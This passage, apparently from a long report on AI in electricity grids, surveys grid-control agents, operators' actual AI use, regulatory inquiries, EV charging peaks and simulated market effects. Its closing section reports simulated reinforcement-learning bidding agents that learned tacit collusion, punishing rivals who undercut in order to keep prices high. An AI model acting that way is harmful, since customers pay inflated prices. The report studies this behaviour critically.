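The basic DQN agent did worse than no agent, because a bad switching action can bring down a grid that would otherwise have survived. The figures for the best methods are peaks reached during training, averaged over four runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

The tree search follows AlphaZero, the program from Google DeepMind that mastered chess and Go. When a line comes close to its limit, the agent simulates an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. At each point it tries the action with the highest value of

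*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average reward from this action in the simulations so far, and *P* is the probability the learned policy assigns to it. *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the current state, and *n* is the number of those in which the agent tried this action. A rarely tried action has a small *n*, which raises its value and leads the search to explore it. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

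Zetto and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance and let the search rely on simulated rewards. This version survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for one guided by a learned policy and a hand-written estimate of each state's value, and it needed less training. A simple reward of 1 for every step survived worked better than complicated rewards that also counted costs or spare capacity. Showing the agent only the line loadings worked as well as showing it everything. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may come more from the search and the hand-written physical rules than from the learned policy.

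This conclusion fits the competition results, but it may not hold for large grids. The 14-substation agent had only 203 actions to search. With more than 70,000 actions, a search needs a way to choose which ones to try, so a learned shortlist may be much more useful. PPO with one hand-written rule also worked on the small grid, reaching 0.99 in RL2Grid, though with different data and a shorter list of actions.

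Imitation learning has done well on the grid with 118 substations. Usually, a neural network learns to copy the single best action found by simulation. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) instead scores all the candidate actions by the resulting line loadings, so the network also learns which other actions would have been nearly as good. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the best version outperformed the leading reinforcement learning agents. It still used a threshold for acting and rules for reconnecting lines, and it simulated its actions before taking them.

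The agent that won the 2023 competition is also still a strong benchmark on that grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a version of it for comparison and describes it as a highly specialised piece of engineering. Nobody has shown that an agent can reliably operate the 118-substation grid in month-long simulations with attacks, and real grids can have thousands of substations.

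### Language models on simulated grids

Language models can run grid software and explain the results in words, which a policy that outputs only probabilities can't do. The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to diagnose faults. The language model decides what to try next, and a conventional solver does the physics calculations. In one example, the agent disconnects a line, calculates the power flow, finds that the voltage is too high at two points, and lowers generator output settings.

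*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested agents built on four language models on three planning problems. All four did well overall, but the one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the failures that would have left the grid with no workable solution. Finding such failures is a main purpose of this kind of study. In the same analysis of failures, agents put low cost ahead of a workable solution simply because the instructions listed cost first, whereas an engineer would know that a cheap plan is useless if it overloads the lines.

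These were planning studies, which leave time for an engineer to check the answer. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes language-model agents for operating power systems as at an early stage. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) combines a language model with reinforcement learning, and its tests include the 2020 and 2022 competition grids.

Language models also help researchers build other kinds of controller. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to help write its code and set up its experiments. An operator could therefore rely on a language model's work even if no language model runs in the control room.

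### PowerGridworld and many agents at once

In most Grid2Op research, one agent controls the whole grid, as a transmission operator does. PowerGridworld, which Chan and colleagues cite in their passage on collective dependence, is a package for problems with many agents, each controlling its own equipment. Biagioni and colleagues designed it for research on systems that mix different devices, such as solar panels, batteries, car charging stations and buildings with adjustable cooling.

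A researcher assembles a simulated system from these parts and decides which parts each agent controls. At each step, all the agents act, and the package calculates how much power each one draws or supplies. A power-flow solver then calculates the effect on the network, such as the voltage at each connection. The researcher can include that effect in the agents' rewards, for example by penalizing all of them when the voltage drops too low.

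A shared penalty matters because agents can together cause a problem that none would cause alone. Suppose 50 agents each learn to charge a battery when electricity is cheapest. If they all start at midnight, the voltage on their street may drop. With a shared penalty, they can learn to take turns, but this is harder than learning alone because each agent's best choice changes as the other 49 change theirs.

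Grid2Op comes with ready-made grids and fixed rules so that researchers can compare agents on the same task, while PowerGridworld is a kit for building new tasks. PowerGridworld's two case studies show that the kit works, but an agent's success in one of them is little evidence that it could run a national grid. Grid2Op would therefore have been closer to Chan and colleagues' point about operating essential infrastructure.

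Some researchers have also divided a Grid2Op grid among several agents, to reduce the number of actions each must consider. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2025 arrangement in which simple regional agents simulate the options in their own areas and each propose an action. A central agent trained by reinforcement learning then picks one. This arrangement did particularly well on a grid with 14 substations, but the regional agents all depend on the central one, so a fault in it could affect every region.

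## How much do real grid operators rely on AI?

Electricity companies widely use AI to forecast demand and inspect equipment, and a few are testing it in studies of new grid connections. There is little sign that any transmission operator lets a trained AI agent switch its lines without human supervision. Allowing this would be riskier than results on simulated grids suggest, because control rooms differ from simulators in several important ways.

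### What a simulator leaves out

A real grid changes much faster than a simulated one. The current on a 50-hertz grid completes 15,000 cycles during one five-minute step in Grid2Op, which calculates only where the power flows settle. Opening a switch might lead to a safe final state but first cause a swing in voltage or frequency that disconnects a power station. An agent that observes only the final states can't learn to avoid this. A data centre's demand can also change sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to AZoM, a science news site.

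Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff from the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz in Germany and National Grid ESO in Britain, write that simulators must become more realistic before operators can use such agents. They add that experts still disagree about how often real switches can operate without wearing out the equipment.

Agents in Grid2Op normally get complete and accurate measurements, but real sensors break, and in some places operators have too few of them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned controller coped with imperfect measurements in the heating network of a German research factory. The controller decided when to run a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The store had three temperature sensors, too few to show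 exactly how much heat it held. Researchers had adjusted the simulator to match the factory, but in a two-day check its totals still differed from measurements by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

The controller ran the real network stably but performed clearly worse than in simulation. A power grid would probably be harder to control. Temperatures change slowly, so the controller only had to act every three minutes, and the factory had more sensors than most industrial sites.

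Training data also contain few of the events that matter most. If a combination of faults occurs on average once in 50 years, there is an 82% chance that ten years of records don't include it. Researchers can add invented faults, as the grid competitions did with attacks on lines, but only those they think of. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports a different problem, which is that learned agents often settle on doing nothing, because the normal switch settings are usually good enough and better ones are rare.

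Lademann and colleagues point out that new components or a new pricing scheme may require changes to the simulator and another round of training.

In most Grid2Op research, the agent is also the only operator. A real transmission operator shares power flows with its neighbours and has to pay independent companies when it changes what their power stations produce. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) notes that operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. They do this partly by agreeing plans with other companies. An agent that waits until a line is nearly full before switching something could disrupt a plan that a neighbour made the day before.

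Finally, a real blackout can have legal consequences, unlike a simulated one, because US power companies must follow mandatory reliability standards. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), it is unclear whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI system's decision breaks a standard as when a person's does. Security rules also require companies to control changes to important systems, which is difficult if a supplier updates the model every few weeks. Keeping a person in charge of each decision avoids some of this uncertainty.

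### Why a fusion device is an easier case

The fusion experiment by Degrave and colleagues shows that a policy trained in simulation can control real equipment. The fusion device, in Lausanne, uses magnetic coils to hold the plasma away from its walls, and the policy adjusted the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The need for fast control therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a learned policy.

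The team prepared the policy for errors in the simulator. They varied physical quantities they didn't know exactly, so the policy learned to work across a range of conditions. They also discouraged it from entering states where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

The device was a much easier case than a public grid because one laboratory controlled all of it and had sensors all around the plasma. An experiment lasted only a few seconds. If the policy lost control, the plasma hit the wall and the experiment ended, and the researchers could study the data and try again. A transmission operator can't stop the grid between attempts, and a failed attempt could cut off millions of people. It also can't train one policy for a fixed machine, because lines go out for repair and new power stations connect all the time.

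### The automation that grids already depend on

Grid operators let machines act unattended long before they used AI. A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault, usually within a fraction of a second. In a simple design, an engineer sets a maximum current and a duration, and the relay disconnects the line if the current exceeds the maximum for longer than that duration.

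Automatic frequency control works over seconds to minutes. In a common form, a controller calculates how far its area's generation is from where it should be:

*error* = (actual exports − planned exports) + *B* × (actual frequency − normal frequency)

The fixed number *B* converts a difference in frequency into megawatts. Suppose an area exports 100 MW less than planned, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, and *B* is 2,000 MW per hertz. The error is −100 − 40 = −140 MW, so the controller signals the area's power stations to produce 140 MW more in total.

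Grids cannot do without this equipment, because no person could open a breaker in a tenth of a second. But engineers wrote the rules it follows, and they can test a relay by feeding it a chosen current and timing its response. It is much harder to predict what a neural network will do in a situation nobody has tested. An operator that replaced a relay with a learned policy would still have automatic control but would know less about how it behaves.

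### Forecasting and maintenance

Most published information on AI use concerns *utilities*, the companies that supply customers with electricity, gas or water. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports that all of them were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% AI agents. These figures count small trials together with systems in daily use, so they are weak evidence of how much work the systems do. The survey also found that utilities had made the most progress in using AI to inspect equipment, monitor its condition, detect faults early and manage outages.

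A different survey suggests that many energy companies are still in the early stages of adopting AI. *Empowering the Grid*, a commentary in POWER Magazine, cites the survey, which polled more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy in October 2025. Although 96% said AI was a strategic focus, 42% were still exploring it or had only begun to introduce it.

Forecasting is one of the established uses of AI in the power sector. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities already use deep learning to forecast weather and demand. Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, is working with Google to adopt AI-driven forecasting. Forecasts only inform people, which is the lowest of the four degrees of delegation, but people base expensive decisions on them. If an operator prepares for 10,000 MW of demand and it reaches 10,600 MW, staff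 have to find another 600 MW at short notice.

In maintenance, grid operators mostly use AI to direct crews to possible problems. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find possible equipment problems before they affect customers and to improve its inspections and maps. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, analyses drone images to help manage the vegetation near its lines. At Netze BW, a German distribution company, engineers photograph equipment in the field and AI reads its label or identifies the insulating material from the colour of a switch, according to NS Energy. The engineers already use this in their daily work, but they still do the repairs.

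### Connection studies and planned outages

Before a new power station or factory connects to the grid, engineers study whether the lines could carry the extra power, even if another component failed. This takes time because they have to simulate many combinations of demand, generation and faults. Rod Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning connections. This is a research collaboration, so it doesn't show that ERCOT already bases its decisions on the results.

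National Grid seems to be further along in New York, where regulators say it has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers. A Utility Dive headline says only that the partnership "could" shorten the wait for power, which suggests the benefit was still a forecast.

Engineers have weeks or months to check the results of a connection study, which makes these studies a safer place to try AI than a control room. But errors may also stay hidden longer. If a study misses a dangerous combination of faults, the mistake may go unnoticed until those faults happen together, perhaps years after the customer connected.

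The US Department of Energy is paying for more tools of this kind through its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the tools were meant to speed up connection studies, manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The funding shows where the department expects AI to help, but it is not evidence that operators use the tools.

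Operators also must decide when to take lines out of service for repair. AI could help compare possible dates, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) proposes an agent for the related task of planning the next day's operation. The New York utilities describe predicting which customers will lose power unexpectedly, which is a different task. There is therefore little evidence that operators use AI to schedule planned outages.

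### Advice to control-room staff

Transmission operators have a strong financial reason to want advice on switching. In Germany, wind farms in the north often produce more power than the lines to the south and west can carry. Managing this congestion cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). A 1% reduction in the 2024 cost would have saved €29 million.

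TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests switch settings to its staff. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* calls it pioneering and reports that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. GridOptions screens the possible settings with fast power-flow calculations. Baidu's competition agent simulated actions in a similar way, but it first used a neural network to draw up a shortlist. GridOptions has no such network, and many people wouldn't call it AI. The same paper describes transmission operators' use of switching in general as minimal.

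RTE has researched learned agents extensively, but the published work doesn't show that one advises its control room every day. Marchesini and colleagues, some of them RTE staff, wrote in 2025 that people still change the grid's topology by hand.

Researchers have demonstrated assistants that would go further. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* monitors the grid for overloads and lost lines. When it detects one, it recommends actions in under three seconds and shows the likely effect of each. Nothing changes until the operator confirms an action. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* also checks whether the grid would survive the loss of another component after each suggested action, and it too leaves the final decision to a person. An older paper, *Towards an AI assistant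 for power grid operators* (2020), set out principles for such assistants and left the first complete versions to later research.

Operators might get much of the benefit without running an AI system in the control room. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) describes a method for choosing a small set of useful switch settings in advance, for different patterns of wind and demand, instead of searching all the settings in real time. On a standard test grid, these settings reduced the cost of generation over a simulated year. An operator could study such a list, print it and train staff on it, so losing the software that produced it would do little immediate harm.

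In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are developing AI tools for grid operators. AZoM reports that they will test the tools in the laboratory's operating centre, where they can simulate emergencies without affecting a live grid. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models on their own sometimes produce made-up answers. Possible uses include deciding which lines to shut off during a wildfire and keeping power flowing during a hurricane.

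Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, argues that grids need such tools because people can't react as fast as data centres can change their demand. That is a good argument for automatic equipment but a weaker one for a tool that gives better information to a person, who still needs time to read it. Advice should help more in a wildfire or hurricane, when operators have minutes or hours to decide.

The industry hasn't yet agreed on how to tell whether an AI system is ready for a control room. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, has started a project, SAFERai.power, to develop shared methods, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. EPRI plans to produce a list of ways AI systems can fail, templates for documenting the risks and a free assessment toolkit. The project's members include two large US grid operators, PJM and MISO,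 as well as Con Edison, Microsoft and the body that writes the reliability standards. If AI already ran important parts of these companies' grids, they would probably have settled on such methods earlier, though companies sometimes adopt a technology before they know how to test it.

### Automatic control in Germany

The most ambitious trials involve low-voltage grids, the local networks that supply homes and small businesses. Stadtwerk am See, a municipal utility on Lake Constance, worked with several research institutes on prototypes of AI-based controllers. NS Energy reports that the project used data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen and successfully simulated control of the estate's grid. Such a controller would even out peaks in demand and, if necessary, reduce the output of local generators such as solar panels. It would act unattended, but the reported success was in simulation.

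Missing measurements are a bigger obstacle on distribution grids than on the transmission grid. German distribution companies often know very little about the state of individual lines, so they would have to install sensors before they could use a sophisticated controller. Manuela Linke, who led the AI4Grids research project until it finished in 2023, says collecting good data and protecting the computer systems can be harder than developing a good algorithm, and both industries lack skilled workers.

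### The New York inquiry into "growing dependency"

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The order only opened an inquiry, although Robert Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. It contains the regulators' concerns but no findings about how much any company depends on AI.

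The utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to file their first reports, and must report twice a year after that, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted standards. The commission is worried about invented information, misconfigured systems, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", where systems work well in normal conditions but fail in unfamiliar ones. Its chairman, Rory Christian, accepted that some uses may benefit New Yorkers. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and already had controls to protect customer data.

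The results will need careful reading because the commission defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. TenneT's GridOptions would count, and so might the automatic frequency control described above if the definition is taken literally. A utility could therefore report a long list of AI systems that are mostly old automation. The order is also addressed to utilities, so the reports may contain little about the New York Independent System Operator, which balances the state's transmission grid.

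Regulators elsewhere know no more. Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, buying power and planning. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned the state's regulator to open a review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports Tong saying that his office knew utilities were using AI, but that the extent was not public. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that the petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. The petitioners want to know how much people supervise each system and which outside companies are involved. Unlike a count of systems, the answers about outside companies could show whether several utilities rely on the same supplier.

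In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by a survey. If it is right, a utility that discovered a bad decision would have trouble finding others like it. Wilden also reports that the inability to audit AI's work is holding back wider use, which may be slowing the growth of dependence.

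### Reliance or dependence?

The evidence shows that grid operators rely on AI for some functions but very little for others. It does not show that any operator has lost the ability to do the work another way.

| Function | Example | What the AI does | Stage | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Santee Cooper with Google | Informs | Established at many utilities; this one is changing over | Reliance |
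| Maintenance | Con Edison, Netze BW | Informs | Daily use | Reliance |
| Connection studies | ERCOT with MIT; National Grid | Informs | Research at ERCOT; deployed at National Grid | Some reliance |
| Planned outages | No clear example | Would recommend | Research | Neither |
| Advice to operators | TenneT | Recommends | Tool exists, but operators switch little | Limited reliance, on a tool that may not be AI |
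| Automatic control | Stadtwerk am See | Would act unattended | Simulation | Neither |

Grid operators seem most likely to become dependent on AI for forecasting. If an AI forecast fails, staff can start from last week's demand or an older statistical model, but these get less accurate as customers change how they use power. German electricity companies still assume that every household uses power in the same pattern over the day. Jann Binder, of a research centre for solar energy and hydrogen, told NS Energy that this now produces serious errors because many homes have solar panels and batteries. An old method can therefore become useless as a fallback even if a company keeps it. Similarly, a benefits office that keeps all its clerks could still be unable to process claims without AI if the number of claims doubles.

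A utility could probably do without AI in maintenance for some weeks, since crews can examine lines and photographs themselves. How well it would cope depends on how many inspectors it has kept, which the Deloitte figures don't show because they cover only AI adoption. Connection studies are even less urgent. Engineers have conventional software for them, and a delay would hurt customers waiting to connect but wouldn't cut off anyone who already has power.

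An operator that lost its switching advice could go back to redispatch, which is expensive but familiar. It would be in more trouble if it had been loading its lines more heavily, expecting the tool to find a remedy after a fault, as in the earlier example with three lines. Operators use switching so little that few can have started doing this.

The German factory is a useful model for automatic control, although its system heats buildings and machines rather than running a grid. The learned controller made only the top-level decisions, while the older controls kept operating the pumps and valves. Whenever the temperature left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller automatically took over until the temperature was safe again. The factory could have switched off the learned controller on any day and still had heat.

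## Does a grid run better or worse as more of its operators use AI?

AI can make a grid cheaper to run and leave it with more spare power, but some of its effects change when many companies or households use it at once. In one simulation, a grid performed well when a few companies used AI but often performed badly when many used it. Electric cars that all charge in the cheapest hour can overload a local grid, and bidding programs can learn to keep prices high. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, though bids by Australian batteries point to a small effect in a real market.

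### A cold week in Europe

In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) used PyPSA, a computer model of power systems, to estimate what AI could do for energy security. According to RAND, the US research institute that published the study, they modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe, when heating strained the grid.

The best results came from software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. It more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. When a grid is almost at its limit, a modest cut in demand can double the reserve. For example, if power stations can supply 100 MW and demand is 95 MW, the reserve is 5 MW. Cutting demand by 6% raises it to almost 11 MW.

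Software that moved demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening, had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

Van Soest and colleagues also found that combining several AI applications wouldn't necessarily improve energy security in every respect, so the benefits of each can't be added up. They warn that the limits of their approach may explain why they found no benefit from AI on the supply side. A cold week is a good test of reserves, but it doesn't show how much the software would save in an ordinary year.

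### A game between generators and aggregators

The cold-week study estimated the effects of particular applications. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as more companies adopt AI, using a mathematical game adapted from one that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The "operators" in this game are companies that use the grid, not the transmission operator that runs it. Generators decide how much power to produce. Load aggregators, which manage the electricity use of many customers as a group, decide how much demand to take on.

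Each operator tries to increase its own payoff, and all of them pay the same penalty when supply and demand differ:

*generator's payoff* = −(*αP*² + *βP*) − *λ*|*M*|

*aggregator's payoff* = *U*(*P*) − *λ*|*M*|

*P* is the power that the operator produces or takes on. *α* and *β* determine a generator's costs, and *U* is an aggregator's benefit from supplying its customers. The mismatch, *M*, is total demand plus the power lost in the lines, minus total generation. *λ* is large enough that every operator has to take the mismatch into account.

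Tapia and colleagues measure the welfare of the whole system as the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and one shared penalty. When a single operator improves its own payoff, welfare rises by the same amount, so self-interest alone can't lower welfare in this game. Welfare falls when an operator makes a bad choice, and it stays low if the others can't repair the damage by acting one at a time.

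At each step, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its decision. If a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off, it keeps its old decision. Otherwise it chooses an action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the payoff from action *a*, and the sum covers every action *b* that the operator can consider. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), so *T* sets how strongly the operator favours better actions. If one of two actions has a payoff 2 higher than the other, the operator picks it about 55% of the time with *T* = 0.1, 88% of the time with *T* = 1, and almost always with *T* = 5, though the chance of picking the worse action never reaches zero.

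In the main experiment, AI-enabled operators can choose any action. The others can choose only actions near their current one, because people can't work out the consequences of every option and may prefer to avoid large changes. The two groups are otherwise the same.

### Few adopters and many adopters

Tapia and colleagues tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled generators, each time with the same number of AI-enabled aggregators. They also tested six AI-enabled operators of one type only. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case. The table gives the welfare values as printed, where −4.5x10e6 presumably means −4.5 million. The best possible value is near zero.

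| AI-enabled operators | What happened | Welfare reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on each side | Rose slowly towards the best outcome | About −1.5x10e4 |
| 3 on each side | Rose faster and stayed fairly stable | About −1.6x10e4 |
| 6, 10 or 12 on each side | Rose faster still, but more runs fell into a poor equilibrium | Around −4.5x10e6 in the runs that fell |
| 6 on one side only | Rose slowly, and was less stable if the six were generators | Not stated |

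An equilibrium is a state that the system returns to after small disturbances. A few runs started to move away from the best outcome but recovered, while none that reached the poor equilibrium left it. Tapia and colleagues plot the runs but don't report how many reached the poor equilibrium. Their list of tests also gives three adopters on each side for the fast and stable case, but their discussion of the results gives six. The number of adopters at which adoption becomes harmful is therefore uncertain, even within the model.

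The operators without AI seem to have kept the system stable because they could make only small mistakes. Suppose a generator's best output is 50 MW, each megawatt above or below that lowers its payoff by 1, and *T* is 0.1. If it can choose any whole number of megawatts from 0 to 100, it will miss the best output by nearly 10 MW on average. If it must stay within 2 MW of the best output, it will miss by only about 1 MW. The generator is equally careful in both cases, but the wider range includes many more outputs far from 50 MW.

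Other operators can also correct a small mistake more easily. If an aggregator takes on 2 MW too much, the next generator can produce 2 MW more, but a generator limited to small changes can't make up for an excess of 60 MW. The next operator the program picks may also be an aggregator, or may make a bad choice of its own. With many AI-enabled operators, large mistakes are more frequent, and one can follow another before anyone has corrected the first.

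In its article for general readers, RAND attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the unexpected moves of those with it. In the working paper's model, however, no operator tries to interpret the others, and the operators without AI mostly protect the system. Better training for staff without AI would therefore be a sensible response to the article's explanation but would do nothing about the problem in the model.

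### Limiting what AI-enabled operators can do

Tapia and colleagues then limited the AI-enabled operators to actions near their current one but left their other advantages in place. The simulations no longer fell into the poor equilibrium. Welfare settled at around −9.7x10e5, about as quickly as in the fast and stable case.

With the limit, the final value was much better than the poor equilibrium but worse than the result with one adopter on each side, at about 65 times as far below zero. A few operators with a wide choice apparently helped the system find the best outcome, while the cautious majority kept it there. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider limit might give similar or better results, but they didn't test one.

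Engineers could use a similar limit on real equipment. A grid company might let an AI agent change a generator's output by at most 5 MW at a time and require a person to approve anything larger. This could be dangerous because emergencies sometimes require larger changes. In the earlier example with three power lines, the operator had to shift 20 MW within minutes of a fault, and an agent limited to 5 MW at a time would have needed four steps or a person's approval.

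Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight of AI, or restricting it to positions on the grid where a bad decision can't do much damage. They add that the system might recover if a central authority could make several operators change their decisions together. Real grids already have such an authority, the transmission operator, which can order a redispatch. The game leaves this out, so recovering from mistakes is probably easier on a real grid than in the game.

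### Is the fall really about AI?

"AI" in the main experiment means only a wider choice of actions. Every operator in the original game already had the full choice, though none was called AI-enabled. When Tapia and colleagues tried to reproduce that game, they couldn't match its results completely, and their version showed the same poor equilibrium before they added any AI. They then limited the choices of the operators without AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that caution by most operators stabilises this game than that AI destabilises it.

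Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages separately. AI-enabled operators got chances to act more often, lost their connections half as often, or had a higher *T* and so picked the best action more reliably. None of these produced the same fall as adoption grew. Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, the main result doesn't cover operators with both a wide choice and a higher *T*. A good AI system would presumably have both, and a high enough *T* would make the large mistakes very rare.

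The study used a single algorithm, and Tapia and colleagues expect some others to do better. The model also doesn't include overloaded lines or blackouts, so a fall in welfare doesn't show how many homes would lose power. RAND released the study as a working paper to invite comments, and it may not have been formally peer reviewed. The study gives regulators a reason to test many AI systems together before allowing them on a grid, but no basis for setting a maximum number of adopters.

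### When every car charges in the cheapest hour

Software that moves demand to cheaper hours can create a new peak, as in the earlier example of 50 batteries that all start charging at midnight. Electric cars are the main concern because each can draw more power than the rest of a typical house. Even simple software can cause this problem, since it only has to follow the same prices as everyone else's.

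Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, used 2025 data to simulate 100 German households that share a local grid. Before any cars responded to prices, the households' combined demand peaked at 143 kW. If half the households got a car that charges at 11 kW and all 50 cars charged at once, the cars alone would draw 550 kW. With electricity prices fixed in advance, the peak rose by 260%, even after Hirth allowed for the extra electricity the cars use.

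But prices change when millions of cars respond to them. In the simulation, the same share of households across Germany would have about 9.5 million such cars. If they all charged in the cheapest hour, they would raise that hour's price until other hours became just as attractive. When Hirth included this effect, charging spread out and the local peak rose by only 5%. Without the allowance for extra consumption, it rose by about a quarter. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 left out the effect of charging on prices.

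The price can protect a local grid only if cars are spread fairly evenly across the country. If only a quarter of local grids have so many cars, perhaps because they serve rich suburbs, the national price responds less and the peak in those grids rises by about three quarters. Hirth also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond, and notes anecdotal evidence that retailers don't yet account for that response. Another simulation in the review, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, included the effect on prices and still found that cars added as much as 40 GW of demand across Germany in single hours.

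Evidence from real households is less reassuring. Five of the six field studies in Hirth's review found a new peak, but four of those peaks appeared under tariffs with cheap hours set in advance, so the price couldn't rise when everyone started charging. The same problem appears in simulations of such tariffs. In one cited by *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), demand at the start of the cheap period exceeded the old evening peak once 15% of households had electric cars. At 50%, the new peak was 60% higher than the old one.

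One remedy is to change what households pay for using the network. Hirth's review includes a simulation by Semmelmann and colleagues of 500 German households with electric cars, heat pumps, solar panels and batteries. When all of them switched from a constant electricity price to one that changed every hour, the cost of strengthening ten typical grids rose from €22 million to €55 million. A *segmented* network charge, which typically costs more per unit once a household draws a lot of power at one time, kept the increase below €1 million. That simulation also used electricity prices that didn't respond to demand, so it may overstate both the problem and how much the charge would save.

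A grid company could instead limit how fast cars charge. This also lowers the peak, but Hirth points out that it makes the cars less useful to the rest of the system, because they can absorb less cheap power and supply less when power is scarce.

### Bidding programs that learn to keep prices high

In many electricity markets, generators bid the price at which they will produce power, and the market operator accepts the cheapest combination of bids whose power the lines can carry. Companies increasingly let programs choose their bids. If each program learns that bidding high is profitable as long as the others also bid high, customers pay more even though nobody has agreed to raise prices. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

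Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether collusion could arise among four simulated generators that learned to bid by reinforcement learning. The simulation ran for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of a small market, which differed in demand, the generators' costs and whether the power lines had limits. The generators had no instructions to collude and couldn't communicate when they bid.

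Prices rose well above the competitive level where the power lines had limited capacity. A generator can charge more without colluding if a full line keeps its rivals' power from reaching its customers, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested for collusion in three of the markets by forcing one generator in each to bid for its own immediate profit. In two of the markets, the other generators lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later raised them again.

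Such a punishment can keep prices high. If a generator earns an extra €100 today by undercutting the others, but the low prices that result cost it €30 a day for ten days, it does better by keeping its bid high. In the third market the other generators didn't punish undercutting, so the limits on the lines probably explain the high prices there.

The researchers then removed almost all of the programs' memory and set them to give very little weight to future profits. The punishments stopped, but the high bids mostly remained. A rule against programs that store their rivals' past behaviour might therefore end the collusion without lowering prices much. More transmission capacity could help customers more where full lines protect a generator from competition. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou left changes to the market's design for later research.

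Their setup may have made collusion easier to learn than it would be in practice. During training, the part of each program that judged its bids could use information about the whole market, including some that real competitors wouldn't normally share. Demand and costs also stayed constant within each market. Some economists doubt that results like these show collusion at all. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes research that attributes the high prices to simple algorithms not trying enough alternatives. If that is right, competition between more capable programs might bring prices back down.

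*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in local markets with two rivals. Profit margins rose after both rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is the clearest real example of an effect that depends on how many competitors adopt a technology, although petrol stations differ from power stations in many ways.

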